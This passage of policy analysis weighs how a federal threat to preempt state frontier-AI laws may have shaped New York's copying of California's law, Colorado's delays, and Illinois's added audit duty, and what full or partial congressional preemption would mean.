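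The federal threat to override state laws may still have influenced what states enacted, even without Congress passing anything. The main argument for overriding them is that companies cannot follow fifty different laws. Hochul weakened that argument by copying California's law, but she also accepted its lighter duties. The federal threat may have encouraged her to do so.

Colorado's delays fit the same explanation, although its legislators were struggling with their law well before the order. The explanation does not fit Illinois, which added a duty that California lacked, and did so seven months after Trump threatened to sue.

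Congress could still override state laws on frontier AI. If it overrides only weaker state laws, as Trahan proposes, Illinois could keep its audits unless the federal duty were at least as strict. If it overrides all of them, even the stricter ones would lose their force.
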